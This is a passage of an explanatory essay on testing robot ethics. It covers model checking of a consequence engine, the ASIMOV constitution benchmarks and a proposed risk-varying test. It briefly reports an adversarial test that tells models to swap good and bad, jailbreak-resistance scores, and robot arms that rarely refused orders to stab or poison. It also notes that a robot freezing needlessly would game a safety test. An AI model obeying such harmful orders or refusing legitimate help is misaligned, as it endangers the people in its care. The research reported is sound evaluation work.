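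The second result is firmer, and it fits the idea that people tolerate less deception when mistakes are dangerous, as they are with pills. But the scenarios also differ in the person's age, the task and the kind of deception, so the survey can't show how much of the difference was due to risk.

### Proving what a robot will do

Model checking, a technique from computer science, covers every situation a program can reach, while surveys and sample dilemmas cover only a handful. The checker begins at the program's starting state and follows every possible next step until it has visited every reachable state. If a stated property fails somewhere, the engineer can look at the steps that led there; otherwise, the checker has proved that the property holds.

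The property can be the robot's ranking of priorities. For the consequence engine, Dennis and colleagues wrote roughly this property: if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts that every other available action would do so too. A counterexample would mean the engine had passed over a safer option.

They used the checker AJPF, which runs the program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model that might leave something out. AJPF needs a finite number of states, so they rebuilt Winfield's hole experiment on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. Two "humans" each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

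Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a "human" who needed help. They did prove a weaker property for each "human": if the robot believes that the "human" is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

This result, surprisingly good for a single robot, comes from a quirk of the grid. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both "humans" set off together, the hole cut it off from the second one. The robot therefore never had to choose between two people it could reach. A care home that read only the proved property would overestimate the robot.

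The property is also about what the robot believes. A robot with a faulty camera could satisfy it while people fell into the hole.

An ordinary model checker gives a yes or a no. A probabilistic one attaches a probability to each step and works out the chance of ever reaching a bad state. Suppose that in each second a swaying man has a 90 per cent chance of steadying himself, a 4 per cent chance of falling and a 6 per cent chance of still swaying. If *x* is the chance that he eventually falls, then

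x = 0.04 + 0.06x, so x = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 0.043

A larger model has one equation like this for each state. Unlike an estimate from 15 simulated runs, the answer has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the 4 per cent figure used as input. Dennis and colleagues exported their program to PRISM, a probabilistic checker, and found that the first "human" never fell into the hole but the second sometimes did.

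Model checking would suit the Andersons' eldercare robot, whose ten yes/no perceptions allow at most 1,024 combinations. A checker could go through them all and list every tie between actions, so that ethicists could review the bad ones before the robot encountered them. Model checking could not establish whether the robot's ranking of actions was a good one, because the same software could also be used to prove that a robot always looks after its battery before its owner.

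Robots controlled by large neural networks have far too many states to check each one, so engineers check recorded runs instead. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which applies logical safety conditions to runs in a simulator. Control programs that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of runs.

### Robots with written constitutions

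Some newer robots take their duties from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules in an AI model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark for testing such rules. The researchers had AI models invent risky situations from photographs and hospital injury reports, and collected 1,140 human labels for whether an instruction was undesirable. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels.

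They also ran an adversarial version, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
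| Best generated set (128 rules) | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, a constitution the length of a short book improved agreement by about four points. Even that comparison slightly favours the constitution, because the model without rules had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. The rules helped much more when something had corrupted the model's own values, so they may be more useful as protection against tampering than as moral guidance.

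Agreement with labels also does not show how a model handles conflicting rules. One generated constitution includes the rules "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans" and "obtain consent before performing any actions". In version B of the chair case, the first rule seems to favour holding the man, but the second forbids it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can occur and leave resolving them to future work.

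Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present a harder successor, ASIMOV-2.0. The leading models of September 2025 did well at reading about danger. On average, they identified the likeliest injury 92.3 per cent of the time and judged whether it was severe 88.7 per cent of the time. They were worse at the things a care robot needs most:

- When asked what effect an action would have on the risk, top models were right 74 per cent of the time.
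- When given a robot's physical limits and asked to point to things it could safely handle, models broke the limits in 39 to 75 per cent of cases.
- When shown a video of an accident, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the last moment for stepping in to within half a second in 56 per cent of cases. A cup knocked off a table a metre high lands in less time than that.

Five people labelled each written scenario, and Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios where the labels differed too much. This filtering makes sense for testing whether a model knows that a child shouldn't swallow his grandmother's pills, but it probably removes cases like version B, where reasonable people disagree about what to do.

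Google DeepMind has since added tests of how a model supervises a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Asking for help matters a great deal when a robot might have misheard a refusal. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

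A care robot that froze whenever someone came within reach would get a perfect score on such a test, even though it would never steady anyone. *ARC* (2026) makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour but doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Recent scores vary widely depending on what is being tested. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts to trick it on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The same month, Cui, Zhao and colleagues tested in *EmbodiSafety* (2026) whether models understand a hazard and choose a safe response. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete decision right in 56.1 per cent of single scenes and 61.5 per cent of longer sequences.

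Robots with real arms have done worse. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, in which three AI systems controlling two-armed robots received orders for five dangerous tasks. They explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A robot that refuses so rarely needs limits built into its motors, regardless of the rules in its constitution.

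### A test that changes only the risk

Almost none of this work shows how a robot's choice changes when a harm becomes more or less likely but the robot's duties stay the same. The driving cases in the Ethical Turing Test give no probabilities, and the pill and game scenarios differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of likelihood. Few designers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey had dealt with uncertainty, so this gap is unsurprising.

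The chair case could serve as such a test. The tester would keep the grip's risks as they are and change only the man's chance of a serious fall if the robot stands back. Each method has a point at which it switches to holding him. With the weights used earlier, and a duty to prevent falls in the third row, the switching points are:

| Method | Version A: no refusal | Version B: he has refused |
|---|---|---|
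| Consequence engine comparing serious harm | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Highest expected utility | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Lowest expected violation | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Limit of 1% on serious injury from any cause | Must hold above 1% | No permitted action above 1% |
| Retrospection with equally ranked theories | 1.2% | Never |

At the original 4 per cent, all five methods hold the man in version A, so a test at that probability alone would not distinguish them. Their results differ in version B, and differ more when the probability is raised. At 10 per cent, the robot that minimises expected violation overrides his refusal, but the one that uses retrospection still does not.

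Testers could ask residents, relatives and nurses the same question. Each person should see only one probability, because people who see two may feel obliged to give different answers. "Four in every hundred people like him" is probably clearer than "4 per cent". Seven probabilities from 0.5 to 90 per cent and two versions of the case would make 14 groups. With about 170 people in each group, the survey would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share who want the robot to hold him. It would need about 2,400 people in total, only slightly more than Laakasuo and colleagues recruited.

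The answers would show where people want the robot to switch and how much they differ. They would not prove that the majority's switching point is correct. But some checks don't depend on anyone knowing the correct point:

- Raising the chance of a fall should never make the robot less willing to hold him.
- A refusal should never make it more willing.
- Listing one bruise as several smaller outcomes, with the same total probability, should change nothing.

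Kolker and colleagues' published formula fails the last check if it counts every attack separately, as in the earlier example of bruises on 50 parts of the arm. A tester could run the same test on a robot with a written constitution by changing only "4 in 100" to "40 in 100" in the description and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

The last stage would take place in a simulator, with the robot estimating the risk itself. The tester would set the true chance of a fall, make the robot's estimate half or double that figure, and count the falls, grip injuries and overridden refusals over several thousand rises. In version B, a robot that minimises expected violation would hold the man at a true risk of 3 per cent if it estimated the risk at 6 per cent. A robot that compares serious harm would hold him at either estimate, so a better sensor would not prevent any of its unwanted grips.
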